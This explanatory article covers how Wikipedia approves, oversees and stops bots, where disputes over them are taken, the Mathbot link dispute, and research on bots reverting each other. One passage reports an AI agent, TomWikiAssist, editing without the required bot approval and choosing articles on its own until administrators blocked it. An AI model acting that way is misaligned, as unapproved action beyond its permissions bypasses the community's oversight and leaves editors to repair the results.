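# How online communities settle disputes over bots and AI agents, from talk pages to wider forums

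## What are bots in communities such as Wikipedia, and who answers for them?

Wikipedia is a free online encyclopedia that volunteers write and maintain. It opened in January 2001 and runs as a wiki, a website whose readers can edit its pages. It has more than 66 million articles in 342 languages, about 7 million of them in English, according to *Wikipedia at 25*, a set of statistics from the Pew Research Center (Seets, Lieb and Smith, 2026). The nonprofit Wikimedia Foundation hosts the encyclopedia and sister projects such as the database Wikidata and the media library Wikimedia Commons. Volunteers write most of the editing rules, and each language edition can set its own.

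Bots have worked alongside Wikipedia's volunteers since 2002. On Wikipedia, a bot is a program that edits pages from its own account, following rules its operator wrote. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the bot and is responsible for it. Researchers have studied how the English edition governs bots far more than they have studied any other edition's approach, and most editions with a bot policy modelled theirs on the English one.

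### How editors work and disagree

Anyone can edit most pages, with an account or, under some restrictions, without one. The software keeps every earlier version, so another editor can easily repair damage by opening the page's history and restoring the previous text, which Wikipedians call a revert. According to Wikipedia's statistics page, reverts make up roughly 4 to 6% of all edits. When saving a change, an editor can attach an edit summary, a short note on what the edit does and why, which stays in the history.

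Editors hold discussions on talk pages. Every article and user account can have one, and a user's talk page is where others leave them public messages. R. Stuart Geiger, a long-time researcher of Wikipedia's bots, explains in a chapter of Lovink and Tkacz's *Critical Point of View* (2011) that the software treats a talk page like any other page, so people comment by editing it. They could delete someone else's comment just as easily, though the page history would show who did it. English Wikipedia now has 8.4 million article talk pages, more than it has articles, because long discussions take up additional archive pages.

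A single revert does not necessarily mean there is a dispute. English Wikipedians often cite an essay called "Bold, Revert, and Discuss". Geiger and Halfaker (2017) note in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* that the essay encourages editors to make changes boldly, undo changes they find unacceptable, and then discuss them. Wikipedians call repeated back-and-forth reverting an edit war. Discussion is supposed to end in consensus, meaning agreement based on the strength of the arguments and not on votes alone.

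Administrators are editors with extra powers, appointed by the community after a public request. They can delete pages, protect them from editing and block accounts, which stops those accounts from editing at all. English Wikipedia had 810 administrators in mid-2026, down from about 1,250 when Geiger and Halfaker wrote. The same count showed about 276,000 active accounts, roughly 340 for each administrator. The Arbitration Committee, an elected panel above the administrators, makes binding rulings on conduct disputes that nothing else has settled.

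### What bots do, and how much of it

Much bot work is routine maintenance, such as repairing broken links, updating statistics and archiving old talk-page discussions. Other bots revert vandalism within moments. A few monitor editors. Geiger's chapter describes 3RRBot, which looked for people who had broken the rule against reverting an article more than three times in 24 hours and reported them to administrators. Bots also write articles. Lsjbot, created by the linguist Sverker Johansson, has written articles in Swedish and in Cebuano, a language of the southern Philippines. The Cebuano Wikipedia is now the second largest by number of articles, though it has relatively few active users.

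*Machines in the Margins* (2025), a review of research on automated content for Wikipedia, describes a study of talk pages by Clément and Guitton, who found that users generally accepted bots but reacted more extremely to those that police compliance with Wikipedia's norms than to those that do repetitive chores. An operator whose bot has no technical faults can therefore still face a good deal of anger.

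Published figures for the bots' share of edits vary widely, mostly because they cover different things. The statistics page gives these counts for 2025, from which the shares follow:

| Where | All edits | Edits by bots | Bots' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | 62 million | 11 million | about 18% |
| All Wikipedias | 172 million | 47 million | about 27% |
| All Wikimedia projects | 517 million | 201 million | about 39% |

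Bots make approximately 15% of Wikipedia's edits, according to *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues, 2026). Geiger's chapter gave about 16% for the English edition fifteen years earlier, so the share there seems to have changed little. A small number of bots make a very large part of those edits. Seets and colleagues write that approved bots make nearly 40% of Wikipedia's edits, but that figure fits all Wikimedia projects together, not Wikipedia alone, and certainly not its English edition.

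### How a bot gets permission

A bot needs permission before it edits articles. Wikipedia's bot policy, as worded in May 2024, starts from the observation that bots can edit far faster than people while each edit gets less scrutiny, so a malfunction can cause severe disruption. The Bot Approvals Group, made up of volunteers with experience of writing and running bots, grants or refuses permission for one defined task at a time. The policy includes an editor's comparison of approval to a driving licence. Drivers can get into trouble for not having one even if they drive well, and they still may not speed once they have one.

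Someone who wants to run a bot registers a separate account for it, usually with a name ending in "Bot", and files a request on a public page. They must state precisely what the bot will do. They also explain whether it will run automatically or with a person assisting, when it will run and at what rate, and link to discussions showing that editors want the task done. Operators should already be editors in good standing with experience of the kind of work they want to automate.

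Any editor can then discuss the request. Members of the group often ask the operator to advertise it on relevant noticeboards, which are public pages where editors raise a particular kind of problem with people not already involved. They have learned to do this because, according to the policy, agreements among a few people on a quiet talk page have frequently led to controversy once the wider community noticed them.

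While the request is open, a member of the group will typically allow a short trial. The bot makes real edits, slowly enough for people to review them, and the operator checks the results and repairs any mistakes. The group can extend the trial if problems turn up, and then it approves or declines the task. To pass, the operator should show that the bot is harmless and useful, does not waste computing resources, follows policy, performs only tasks for which there is consensus, and leaves informative edit summaries and messages. Closed requests stay in a public archive, where anyone with a later complaint can look up what the bot was allowed to do.

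After approval, a bureaucrat (an editor who can change other accounts' rights) gives the account the bot flag. The flag lifts some technical limits and, by default, hides the bot's edits from the list of recent changes that editors scan for problems. This spares editors many routine entries, but it also removes much of the casual checking, which is one reason so much of the scrutiny comes before approval.

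Some requests get more scrutiny than others. The group can approve simple, uncontroversial tasks without a trial. In December 2006, one member approved a bot that signed other people's unsigned comments. The approval came about a day after the bot's operator had answered a few technical questions, and nobody else joined the discussion. Some automated edits don't need a request at all. Operators may run a handful of tests in the sandbox, a practice page, and use a program on their own user pages as long as it causes no disruption.

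Some tasks face stricter requirements, however good the code is. Unsupervised bots should not normally correct spelling or grammar, for instance, because a program cannot reliably tell an error from a deliberate spelling in a quotation or a name. Reverting vandalism also takes judgment, but the community can agree on an acceptable rate of mistaken reverts. The operator of a bot with administrator powers must already be an administrator, and the community must discuss the task separately before the technical review.

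Geiger and Halfaker write that the Bot Approvals Group has existed in some form since 2004, while *Bot approvals group, checkuser nominations briefly held on RfA*, a 2008 report in Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, The Signpost, dates it to March 2006, with seven members. The group may have begun informally in 2004 and been formally established in 2006.

The group's own legitimacy was disputed early on. New members joined mainly through nominations on its talk page, and critics felt that the community had too little say. In May 2007 an editor proposed deleting the group's page, arguing that the group had built a self-perpetuating bureaucracy. The proposal failed. The group then tried open membership for anyone with the right experience, but ended the experiment in February 2008 after a member who had nominated himself approved a bot that broke the bot policy. Under the 2024 policy, a candidate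 has to advertise the application on several community pages, and an uninvolved bureaucrat closes the discussion after seven days.

### What the operator owes the community

The operator remains responsible for a bot after the group approves it. The bot's account counts as an alternative account of its operator, whose name must appear prominently on the bot's user page. The operator also has to repair any damage a faulty bot causes. These rules apply even if the operator has given other editors a way to control the bot.

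The policy also requires anyone who runs a bot to give prompt, civil help to editors who read its messages. This help must be available on a wiki page. Operators may also take questions by email or on an outside site such as GitHub, where programmers share code, but these cannot replace the talk page, because outside sites may require separate registration and email can reveal who is writing. Operators should reply from their own accounts, not the bot's. If a bot and its operator have both been inactive for two years, the bot loses its flag and its approvals expire after a week's notice.

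The policy encourages operators to publish their source code but does not require it, so an editor who objects to a bot often has to judge it by its edits, its edit summaries and its operator's explanations. Operators can usually make small fixes to an approved task without a new review, but a completely new task needs one. Geiger and Halfaker mention a case from the German Wikipedia in which a developer took a bot beyond its approved task, setting off a controversy that the community had to resolve.

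### Two ways to stop a bot

Administrators can block a bot's account on grounds that include running without approval, straying from the approved task and editing while logged out, which would leave the bot's changes unlabelled. A block needs only one administrator and takes effect at once, so it suits a bot that is damaging pages faster than anyone can discuss them. Many operators also put a stop button on the bot's user page, and the policy recommends trying that first.

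Withdrawing a bot's approval is slower than blocking it. Any editor can request a re-examination on the bots' noticeboard, where editors can discuss whether the task was a good idea in the first place, which a block leaves open. The bot can then lose its permission or its flag, or keep both under new conditions. Operators who ignore complaints can lose approval for that reason alone, even if the bot works well.

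Administrators can also act against newer kinds of unapproved programs, such as AI agents. An AI agent is a program built on a large language model that chooses its own steps towards a goal and can act and argue in text. In March 2026, administrators blocked an agent called TomWikiAssist for editing without bot approval. Gizmodo reported that, according to the agent's own blog, it had been instructed to edit Wikipedia but had picked the articles itself.

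It is less clear whether the older rules fit such a program. The policy's section on "bot-like editing" requires disruptive mass edits to stop, whether they were made by a bot, by a person using a script, or by hand. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, an article about the episode, describes editors who thought this section already covered AI agents and others who pointed out that an agent can do worrying things at a human pace and volume. The objection has some force, because the section was written mainly to address fast, high-volume editing.

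### Other language editions

Dozens of other Wikipedias, including the Japanese, French, Italian and Spanish editions, have their own bot policy and their own approval process or group. Approval on one edition does not automatically allow a bot to run on another. However, English Wikipedia allows globally approved bots that meet its local requirements.

Global approval exists because many small wikis have too few people to run their own approval process. Geiger and Halfaker describe it as much stricter than local approval. The operator of Addbot, a bot that removed redundant links between language editions in 2013, obtained it on top of approvals from several larger communities. Stewards, volunteers whose powers extend across Wikimedia's wikis, handle the requests. As of April 2025, anyone using *Steward requests/Bot status* to seek bot status on a particular wiki had to link to a local vote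 or discussion, or explain why there was none. A standard bot policy applied to wikis with no community. Stewards can check that a bot looks safe, but there may be nobody on the wiki to notice when it goes wrong.

### Who does the overseeing

The Bot Approvals Group and the administrators hold the formal powers over bots, but there are few of them. In 2008 the group had 28 members, and only half were active. Most faults are found by ordinary editors, who keep watchlists of pages they care about and ask about changes that look wrong. Anyone can undo a bot's edit or write to its operator, and the operator has to answer a newcomer as well as an administrator.

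It is harder to say how many people do this in practice. Reeves and colleagues analysed nearly 25 years of edits to English Wikipedia and found that participation had fallen most on the pages where editors debate policy. The share of active users who took part in discussions on policy and project pages in a given month fell from a peak of 7% to 0.8% by June 2025. On article talk pages, it fell only from 9.7% to 9.2%. The most active 1% of editors also came to make a larger share of the edits on both kinds of talk page. There may therefore still be plenty of people to discuss a bot's mistakes on the talk page of the affected article, while a small and possibly tired group makes the decisions about the bot.

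These figures count only edits, so they leave out the times an editor checks a bot's work and finds nothing to change. Reeves and colleagues make the related point that people who do not edit in a space may still know what goes on there. Discussion has declined, but the figures do not show that vigilance has declined equally.

### Two meanings of "bot conflict"

People use the phrase "bot conflict" for two different things, which Geiger and Halfaker insist on distinguishing. In a bot-bot conflict, two bots undo each other's work because their instructions clash, and neither may be able to detect it. A conflict about bots is a disagreement among people over what bots should do and how. It can run for months on a talk page without any reverts, and it can concern a bot that has never touched another bot's edits.

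Bots sometimes have clashing instructions because their operators disagree, but often there is no such disagreement. Two operators who have never heard of each other may have written incompatible rules by accident, and a short message between them could be enough to fix the problem.

Geiger and Halfaker also distinguish three kinds of conflict among people, a scheme they borrow from Hinds and Bailey's research on teams whose members work in different places. Task conflict is about what needs doing, process conflict is about how to do it, and relationship conflict is about how people treat each other.

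A dispute over a bot that archives old talk page discussions could be a task, process, or relationship conflict. It is a task conflict if some editors want old discussions archived and others want them left where readers can find them. It is a process conflict if everyone wants archiving, but one operator's bot moves a discussion after a week of silence and another operator thinks it should wait three months. If the second operator, upset by a rude reply, then writes a program to undo everything the first operator's bot has ever done, it is a relationship conflict, even if the operators say it is about archiving.

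All three could look the same in the page history, as one account reverting another. Geiger and Halfaker argue that it is difficult, perhaps impossible, to distinguish them using only the record of who reverted whom and when, so someone has to read the edit summaries and the surrounding discussion. The kinds also overlap, since a process conflict that drags on can easily turn personal.

Who can settle a dispute depends on whether it concerns the bot's task or its operator's behaviour. The Bot Approvals Group can rule on whether a task has consensus and set conditions on how a bot performs it, but under the bot policy it has no authority over operators or their behaviour. An editor whose real complaint is that an operator was insulting has to use the ordinary channels for disputes between people.

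## How does a complaint about a bot move from a talk page to a wider forum?

An editor who thinks a Wikipedia bot is doing harm normally writes to its operator, since no office takes complaints about bots. If they cannot agree, one of them raises the question on a page that more people read. Some of those readers will have powers that the editor and operator lack, and others will have no stake in the answer.

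The table lists the main venues, starting with the smallest. Editors usually try them in roughly this order, but no rule requires it, and they can report an urgent fault straight to the administrators.

| Venue | Who takes part | Who decides | What can follow | What sends a dispute onward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's talk page | The operator, the editor who objects, anyone watching | The operator | A fix, a pause or a refusal | Silence or deadlock |
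| Talk page of the article or subject project | Editors who work on the topic | Those editors, by consensus | Changes to their own pages; a request that the operator leave some pages alone | A clash with another project or a site-wide rule |
| Bots noticeboard | Operators, the Bot Approvals Group, any other editor | The group, on approval only | New conditions on a task, or the end of its approval | Doubt about whether the community wants the task |
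| Administrators' noticeboards | Administrators and any other editor | One administrator for a block; the community for a ban | Blocks, bans, limits on a person's automated editing | Conduct problems that keep coming back |
| Village pump and requests for comment | Anyone, including volunteers who signed up for invitations | The participants, by consensus | A new or changed rule; a yes or no to a kind of task | An operator who ignores the result |
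| Arbitration Committee | The parties and anyone with evidence | The elected arbitrators, by vote | Binding bans and restrictions, loss of special powers | Nothing: only the committee hears appeals |

### The operator's talk page

The most direct way to get a bot fixed is to message its operator, who can change the code. The editor who complains cannot order a change, but the operator has a duty to answer. Geiger and Halfaker point out that this duty begins before approval. A proposed bot will not get permission to run if the applicant does not deal adequately with editors' concerns.

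The message is also public, so other people who have seen the same fault can add examples. If the conversation goes badly, an editor can link to it from the next venue, where people will probably ask early on whether anyone has talked to the operator. Operators also use these pages to contact each other. In August 2009, RussBot's operator wrote to Cydebot's after an administrator updated one bot's instructions but forgot the other's, which left the two bots moving the same articles back and forth between categories.

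Sometimes the bot's operator is the wrong person to ask about an edit. Many bots carry out decisions that editors have already reached, for instance by removing a deleted image from all the articles that used it. By convention, the edit summary then names the discussion behind the edit, usually after the word "per". Geiger and Halfaker found the same convention on the Spanish and French Wikipedias. An editor who dislikes that kind of edit disagrees with the decision itself, and can follow the edit summary to the discussion where it was made.

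### Article and project talk pages

Some complaints are about how a bot treats a particular set of pages, and the people who know those pages best may never have heard of the bot's operator. They discuss a single article on its talk page. For a whole subject, they often use the talk page of a WikiProject, a group of volunteers who look after articles on a topic such as mathematics or military history.

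These editors can tell whether a bot has damaged a formula or merely tidied it. They can rearrange their own pages to avoid the problem, or ask the operator to skip those pages. They can also use a marker to request that bots stay off a page, though this works only if the operator has programmed the bot to look for it.

Under Wikipedia's policy on consensus, a few editors in one place cannot override an agreement of the wider community, so a project cannot vote to exempt its articles from a general guideline. No project outranks another, so when two of them want a bot to do opposite things, the talk page of either is a poor place to settle the dispute.

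### The bots noticeboard

A complaint posted on the bots noticeboard, known in 2011 as the bot owners' noticeboard, reaches people who write and run bots. They may recognise a fault from the pattern of bad edits. They can also tell whether the code has an error or the task itself was a bad idea, which the editor who first noticed the problem may be unable to do.

When the Bot Approvals Group re-examines a task there, the conditions it sets can be quite small. In March 2012, contributors to *Wikipedia talk:Bot policy/Archive 25* (2011) discussed automated edits that change a page's code but nothing a reader would see. The day before, AutoWikiBrowser, an editing program that some operators use, had gained an option to skip such edits. One contributor suggested that the group could require particular operators to keep the option switched on. Another replied that anyone could disable it in the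 source code within a couple of minutes. The first contributor more or less accepted this, saying that the option only removed the excuse that the edits were unpreventable and that the community otherwise had to trust its operators. That trust is easier than it sounds because everyone can see what a bot does afterwards.

The group has less power over whether a task should exist. In February 2012 an editor rewrote part of the policy to state explicitly that the group may decline a request that does not show consensus for the task. The group therefore has to judge whether consensus exists, but it cannot create it. If a complaint shows that editors never agreed to a task, or have since changed their minds, the group can suspend the work while the wider community decides. Its members can join that discussion, but they have no more say than anyone else.

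### The administrators' noticeboards

Administrators have a general noticeboard and a second one for incidents that need prompt attention. Editors go there when a bot is doing damage and its operator is not answering, or when the complaint is about the operator rather than the bot. A single administrator can block the bot, but restricting a person usually requires a discussion, in which any editor may argue for a ban or a narrower restriction, such as an order to stop making automated edits. An administrator who took no part in the discussion judges the consensus and carries it out.

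Such discussions can get stuck on whether there was a bot at all. In October 2011, a contributor to Wikipedia's bot policy talk page explained the origin of the rule on bot-like editing. Some users whose edits looked like the work of a badly written program had derailed every discussion of those edits by insisting that they had made them by hand. The rule made that defence pointless because it also covers edits made by hand.

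These noticeboards work much better for stopping a bot than for deciding how it should work. Many readers are there to deal with some other emergency and will soon lose interest in a question about how a bot should format links.

### The village pump and requests for comment

The village pump is a group of central discussion pages, with separate sections for policy, technical matters and new proposals. A request for comment is a more formal way to ask the community a question. An editor writes a short, neutral statement of the issue, and a bot adds it to topic lists and notifies volunteers who have signed up to hear about such requests. The discussion normally runs for 30 days. It can take place at the village pump or on an ordinary talk page, so a complaint sometimes stays on its original page while many more people join the discussion.

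When the discussion ends, an uninvolved editor may write a closing statement that weighs the arguments and sets out what the participants agreed, though some requests never get one. A clear result can supply the consensus that the Bot Approvals Group could not, by establishing whether editors want this kind of edit, reject it, or want it only on certain pages. The group can then approve, alter or withdraw tasks to match, and administrators can act against an operator who ignores the result.

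Editors who want help without a month of debate can ask for a third opinion if only two people disagree, or take an argument over content to the dispute resolution noticeboard. Volunteers there try to guide the parties towards agreement but cannot impose one. Of 2,520 cases up to mid-2020, only 237 ended in a resolution, while 149 ended in failure and 2,134 closed without a result. Volunteers turned many cases away because the parties had not tried other routes first, so the figures reflect how often people come too early more than how well mediation works.

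### The Arbitration Committee

The Arbitration Committee had 15 members in October 2025. Any editor may ask it to take a case, and the arbitrators vote on whether to accept. They generally expect that other attempts to settle the dispute have failed. If they accept the case, the parties and other editors submit evidence, and the arbitrators vote on findings and remedies.

Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee rules on how people have behaved and leaves the content of the encyclopedia to its editors. David Hoffman and Salil Mehra analysed the committee's cases in "Wikitruth Through Wikiorder" (*Emory Law Journal*, 2009) and found that it had generally kept to this principle. In a dispute about a bot, the committee can therefore find that an operator ignored consensus or treated critics badly, and can forbid that person to run bots. It has imposed such restrictions on operators. It does not normally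 decide whether the bot's edits improved the articles, so a community that has waited for a ruling may still have to discuss that question.

### Nobody assigns the cases

Any editor may raise a complaint and choose the venue, and replies come from whoever happens to read it and wants to respond. Outside arbitration, a complaint has no file number, and no official is responsible for passing it on. Geiger and Halfaker describe the system as decentralised consensus-building based on formal policies and processes, the same principles by which Wikipedians edit articles.

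A May 2011 thread on Wikipedia's bot policy talk page shows how someone with a complaint can be unsure where to take it. Yobot, an approved bot, was replacing the codes for Greek letters with the letters themselves. A capital alpha looks just like a Roman A, so someone editing the page could no longer tell which one it was. This hardly matters in a passage of Greek, but the bot treated single letters the same way. An editor contested the task on the bots noticeboard, and Yobot's operator suggested that it was a matter for the Manual of Style, Wikipedia's guide to writing and formatting. The editor thought the problem went beyond one bot and asked on the policy's talk page which forum was right.

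A week later the editor announced that, since nobody had responded, the Bot Approvals Group must be refusing to decide. The editor planned to take the question to the Manual of Style's talk page and, if a consensus formed there, change the bot policy to match. Others then began to reply. One contributor agreed that bots should not make the change, and had thought this was already established, but disagreed about which section of the policy covered it. Another explained that the group had no special authority over the policy and did not decide what counted as consensus. This contributor thought the best place to raise a problem with an approved bot was the bots noticeboard, where the complaint had started at least two weeks earlier.

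Nobody in this exchange was being obstructive, and most of what they said about the rules was correct, but nobody was responsible for answering. The same looseness also helped the editor, because a user with no special powers could contest an approved task, take the matter to a different group of people, and propose rewriting the policy if that group agreed.

Andrea Forte and Amy Bruckman studied this spread of authority in *Scaling Consensus* (2008) and, with Vanessa Larco, in *Decentralization in Wikipedia Governance* (2009). For the second paper, they interviewed twenty people who had held various responsibilities on English Wikipedia. They concluded that governance was becoming more decentralised as the community grew, with WikiProjects such as the military history project, their main example, acting as a kind of local government. They saw the same pattern in Elinor Ostrom's research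 on fisheries, pastures and other shared resources, where lasting arrangements tend to let the people affected make many of their own rules, within a larger system that handles what they cannot.

Bots don't fit that picture well, because a project can govern its own articles, but a bot may edit the articles of hundreds of projects in a night, under a permission that none of them gave. This is a large part of why disputes about bots move beyond local pages. The interviews also describe a community that was still building its institutions. Authority is probably spread as widely today, at least formally, but many fewer people are using it if Reeves and colleagues are right about how few active users now join policy discussions.

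### What a wider audience adds, and what it costs

Newcomers to a dispute may know things that the first participants don't, such as that another bot depends on the format under discussion, or that editors settled the same question four years ago. They are also less likely to have written the code or spent years maintaining the affected pages. A decision that many people reach publicly, after proper notice, is harder to dismiss as the work of a clique. This matters a great deal in a volunteer community, which relies on the losing side to keep contributing.

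A wider forum has a bigger audience, but it may not be a neutral one, because such forums attract regulars. Elijah Mayfield and Alan Black, who modelled English Wikipedia's deletion debates in 2019, found that more than 160,000 users had taken part, but 1,218 of them had written over half the comments. The first vote in a debate also helped to predict the result. Later participants may have been following that vote, or it may have been right because the case was obvious. Someone who widens a discussion to get fresh opinions may therefore hear from many of the usual participants. The pool is probably narrower for a technical subject like bots.

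Each move to a new forum also takes time, because new participants have to read the old argument or the original ones have to repeat it. Meanwhile, the bot either keeps making edits that some people want stopped or sits idle while work that others want done piles up. The operator or a critic may give in out of exhaustion, which outsiders may mistake for consensus.

Either side may be tempted to pick the friendliest forum. An editor who expects to lose among bot operators can go to a subject project that dislikes bots, and an operator can do the reverse. Wikipedians call this forum shopping and frown on it. They also forbid canvassing, which means notifying people selectively to sway a discussion. In December 2024 the Arbitration Committee banned two editors and restricted three others for canvassing in a dispute over articles on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. Canvassing is not always easy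 to distinguish from a legitimate notice. Telling a project that a bot may change its articles is a courtesy, but it also alerts the people most likely to object. Editors usually handle this by posting the same neutral notice where each side will see it.

### A dispute in full: Mathbot's links

Geiger and Halfaker came across one of the best-documented examples while investigating a minor clash over link formatting between Mathbot and another bot. Mathbot maintained 54 alphabetical index pages of mathematicians and mathematical topics. When someone placed an article in one of several mathematics categories, the bot added it to the right index page at its next daily update.

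Mathbot's lists included redirects, which forward the reader to another title, as "Poset" does to "Partially ordered set", and disambiguation pages, which list articles that share a name. English Wikipedia's guidelines discourage direct links to either, and members of another project, WikiProject Disambiguation, ran bots that repaired such links. Those bots would correct Mathbot's lists, and Mathbot would restore the old links at its next update.

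A member of the disambiguation project noticed this and wrote on the talk page of Mathbot's developer. The developer insisted the lists were useful as they were and asked the operators of the repairing bots to add an exception.

That answer had a long history. On Wikipedia's *Talk:List of mathematics articles* (2002), an editor had explained that the list was meant to let people follow changes to every page even remotely related to mathematics in a single operation. It relies on a software feature that shows recent edits to all the pages a given page links to. The editor wrote that the list was "not primarily for public consumption" and that its alphabetical order was unimportant. For that purpose, a link to a redirect is not a mistake, because it lets editors notice when someone points the redirect elsewhere or turns it into an article.

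By 2011 the project relied on its automated tools. A member told The Signpost (2011) that the tools let the project track its huge number of articles without manual effort or tags on talk pages. Editors had too little time to improve all the articles that needed it, and less complete lists would have left them even less.

The disambiguation volunteers had a good case too. The lists sat among the encyclopedia's articles, where readers could find them and the guidelines on links applied. A reader who follows a link to a disambiguation page has to choose again from a menu. An exception would also have meant changing several bots to suit one. The volunteers argued that if the mathematicians needed an index for their own work, it belonged with the project's internal pages, which have their own namespace (a part of the wiki marked by a prefix in page titles).

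The two sides did not settle the dispute on the developer's talk page, and the debate moved to the talk page of WikiProject Mathematics. This brought in people who used the lists and could say what they needed, but it was also one side's own forum. A decision there in Mathbot's favour would have looked as if the project were exempting itself from a general guideline. The participants then opened a separate discussion with a straw poll, an informal count of opinion, and advertised it more widely to attract third parties, and dozens of people took part.

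Geiger and Halfaker report that the argument began over the task, moved on to the process, and eventually became personal for some participants. It lasted over two months and ran to 17,500 words, more than an hour's reading for anyone catching up before commenting. The participants finally agreed that Mathbot would follow the guidelines on redirects and disambiguation pages in the lists published among the articles, and would keep separate lists for the mathematicians on their project's internal pages.

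The disambiguation volunteers had suggested something close to this at the start, so the wider audience's main contribution was probably to make the idea acceptable. Mathbot's developer could give way more easily to dozens of editors, many of whom had no bot in the argument, than to the operators of the bots that kept undoing Mathbot's work. The mathematicians also kept their index, which they might have lost if editors had simply ruled on the guideline. The agreement did not require anyone to block a bot or withdraw its approval, but it left Mathbot with a second set of lists to maintain.

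## How much conflict do bots cause, and is it resolved?

A dispute arose after other bots kept changing Mathbot's links and Mathbot kept changing them back. A program can easily count reverts like these in any language without understanding the text, and researchers have used them to estimate how often bots conflict. Two teams published estimates in 2017 and drew almost opposite conclusions. A group led from the Oxford Internet Institute concluded that even well-meant bots can keep undoing each other's work for years. Geiger and Halfaker, who repeated and extended that study, concluded that nearly all such reverts were routine maintenance.

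### The evidence for long-running conflict

In *Even good bots fight*, Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2017) analysed edits to 13 language editions of Wikipedia from 2001 to 2010, roughly its first ten years. They started with 6,627 accounts that had some form of "bot" in their names or held official bot status. After checking the accounts' user pages, they kept the 1,549 that were bots and linked each one to its owner.

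To find reverts, they computed a hash, a short code that changes if the text changes, for every version of every article. Two versions with the same hash are almost certainly identical, so the later edit must have restored the earlier version. They counted each restoration as a revert of whoever made the first edit after the restored version, and left out reverts between a bot and its owner.

Over the decade, the average bot on English Wikipedia reverted other bots 105 times, while the average human editor reverted other people 3 times. The average for bots was 24 on the German edition and 185 on the Portuguese. Tsvetkova and her co-authors point out that bots make far more edits than people, so these totals do not show that bots are more prone to conflict. The preprint of *Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2016) reports a lower rate for bots on English Wikipedia,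 with 2 reverts of other bots per 1,000 bot edits, compared with 79 reverts of other people per 1,000 human edits.

The argument for conflict rests more on what happened between particular pairs of bots. The researchers described each pair with three measures:

- Latency is the average time between one revert and the next, calculated on a logarithmic scale.
- Imbalance is |a − b| / (a + b), where a and b are the numbers of times each editor reverted the other.
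- Reciprocity is the number of times the reverting editor changed, divided by the number of times it could have changed, which is a + b − 1.

If two bots alternate for ten reverts, their imbalance is 0 and their reciprocity is 1. If one bot makes all ten, the imbalance is 1 and the reciprocity is 0.

Bots were slower to revert each other than people were, and their reverts were more often mutual. The typical gap between reverts was about a month for bots, while the gaps for people clustered around two minutes, 24 hours and a year. The researchers thought this was probably because bots work through articles systematically and have to limit their editing speed, whereas people can get live alerts about the few pages they follow. Among pairs on English Wikipedia with at least one revert between them, 46% of bot pairs had reverted in both directions, compared with 9% of human pairs.

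The team also sorted the pairs with more than five reverts into four types. On English Wikipedia, 43% of the human pairs had fast, one-sided exchanges, compared with 20% of the bot pairs. The researchers used these types only to compare bots with people, and did not claim that the types occur naturally. One of their two statistical checks suggested that the data did not fall into clear groups.

The number of reverts between bots kept rising during the decade, and the share of bot pairs that reverted each other did not fall. Tsvetkova and colleagues inferred that owners had not become quicker at spotting conflicts. They blamed Wikipedia's bottom-up organisation, in which individuals create and run bots "without a formal mechanism for coordination with other bot owners". This somewhat understates the role of the Bot Approvals Group and its noticeboard, though nobody tests every new bot against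 all the existing ones.

The worry is reasonable, because two programs that undo each other once a month waste effort even if their owners are on excellent terms, and a monthly edit is easy to overlook on a busy watchlist. But the researchers qualified their claim in ways that much of the later publicity did not. They wrote that these disagreements were a small part of what bots did. Most involved bots that maintained links between language editions. Wikidata had begun to take over those links in 2013, so the researchers believed that the conflict they had observed no longer occurred.

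The Oxford Internet Institute's press release, *Computer bots are more like humans than you might think*, highlighted fights lasting years. In it, Luciano Floridi, one of the study's authors, said that even cooperative agents often coordinate only because of a framework of rules, which people need to design as carefully as the agents themselves. Wikipedia already had such a framework, so the question was whether it worked.

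### How cooperation can look like conflict

The Oxford findings surprised Geiger and Halfaker, because almost a decade of research on how Wikipedia governs its bots had mentioned no conflict on that scale. They suspected the problem was treating a revert as a sign of conflict, and they open their paper with a bot that would appear to be involved in a lot of conflict by that standard.

Between 5 and 25 March 2013, Addbot reverted 146,614 contributions that other bots had made to English Wikipedia. Each article used to contain a hidden list of links to articles on the same subject in other languages, so that a reader of "Japan" could jump to "Japon" on the French edition. Dozens of bots had kept these lists up to date for years. The lists became redundant once Wikidata stored the links centrally, so Addbot removed them from each article after checking that Wikidata had them.

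Addbot's operator, Adam Shoreland, had asked for permission on 14 February for the task, the 32nd he had proposed for the bot. The Bot Approvals Group discussed and approved it within two days. He also set up a central page that recorded the approvals from different editions and showed where and when the bot would run. Addbot was right to remove the links, just as the other bots had been right to add them, and it finished the job without major objections.

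Addbot's run came after the period that Tsvetkova's team studied, so it didn't affect their figures. But it shows how their measure would have classified a large, well-organised cleanup.

Geiger and Halfaker's other main example does come from that period. Members of the Oxford team had cited Xqbot and DarknessBot in press interviews as an example of bots in conflict. Both bots repaired double redirects, which appear when someone renames an article. The old title becomes a redirect to the new one, but other redirects may still point to the old title, so a reader who follows one is forwarded twice. A bot looks for a chain in which A leads to B and B leads to C, and changes A to lead straight to C.

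The page in question was "Japan-United States relations", which had once been the article itself:

1. In July 2008, an editor renamed the article to replace the hyphen with a longer dash, as the style guide then recommended. The title with the hyphen became a redirect to the new title.
2. On 15 February 2009, another editor added spaces around the dash. The title with the hyphen now led to the unspaced title, which led to the spaced one. Less than five hours later, Xqbot pointed it straight to the spaced title.
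3. In September 2009, a third editor took the spaces out again, citing the style guide. DarknessBot then pointed the title with the hyphen back to the unspaced title.

DarknessBot's edit made the page identical to the version before Xqbot's edit, so any standard method would count it as one bot reverting another. Another 24 such reverts followed within minutes, because other redirects to the same article needed the same repair. But the two bots were running the same code for this task, and either would have made the other's edits if it had got there first. If anyone disagreed, it was the editors who renamed the article, and they may only have been following a change in the style guide.

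This also explains how bots can take turns for years without having conflicting instructions. Whenever people change their minds about a title, a bot tidies up, and it may be a different bot each time.

Some routine bot work looks even more like an edit war. One bot adds a notice when an administrator protects a page from editing, and another removes it when the protection expires. On the page where editors and bots report vandals to English Wikipedia's administrators, some bots add reports and others remove those that administrators have dealt with. Removing a report counts as reverting the bot that added it, and Geiger and Halfaker found 54,946 reverts between bots on that page alone.

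### Sorting half a million reverts

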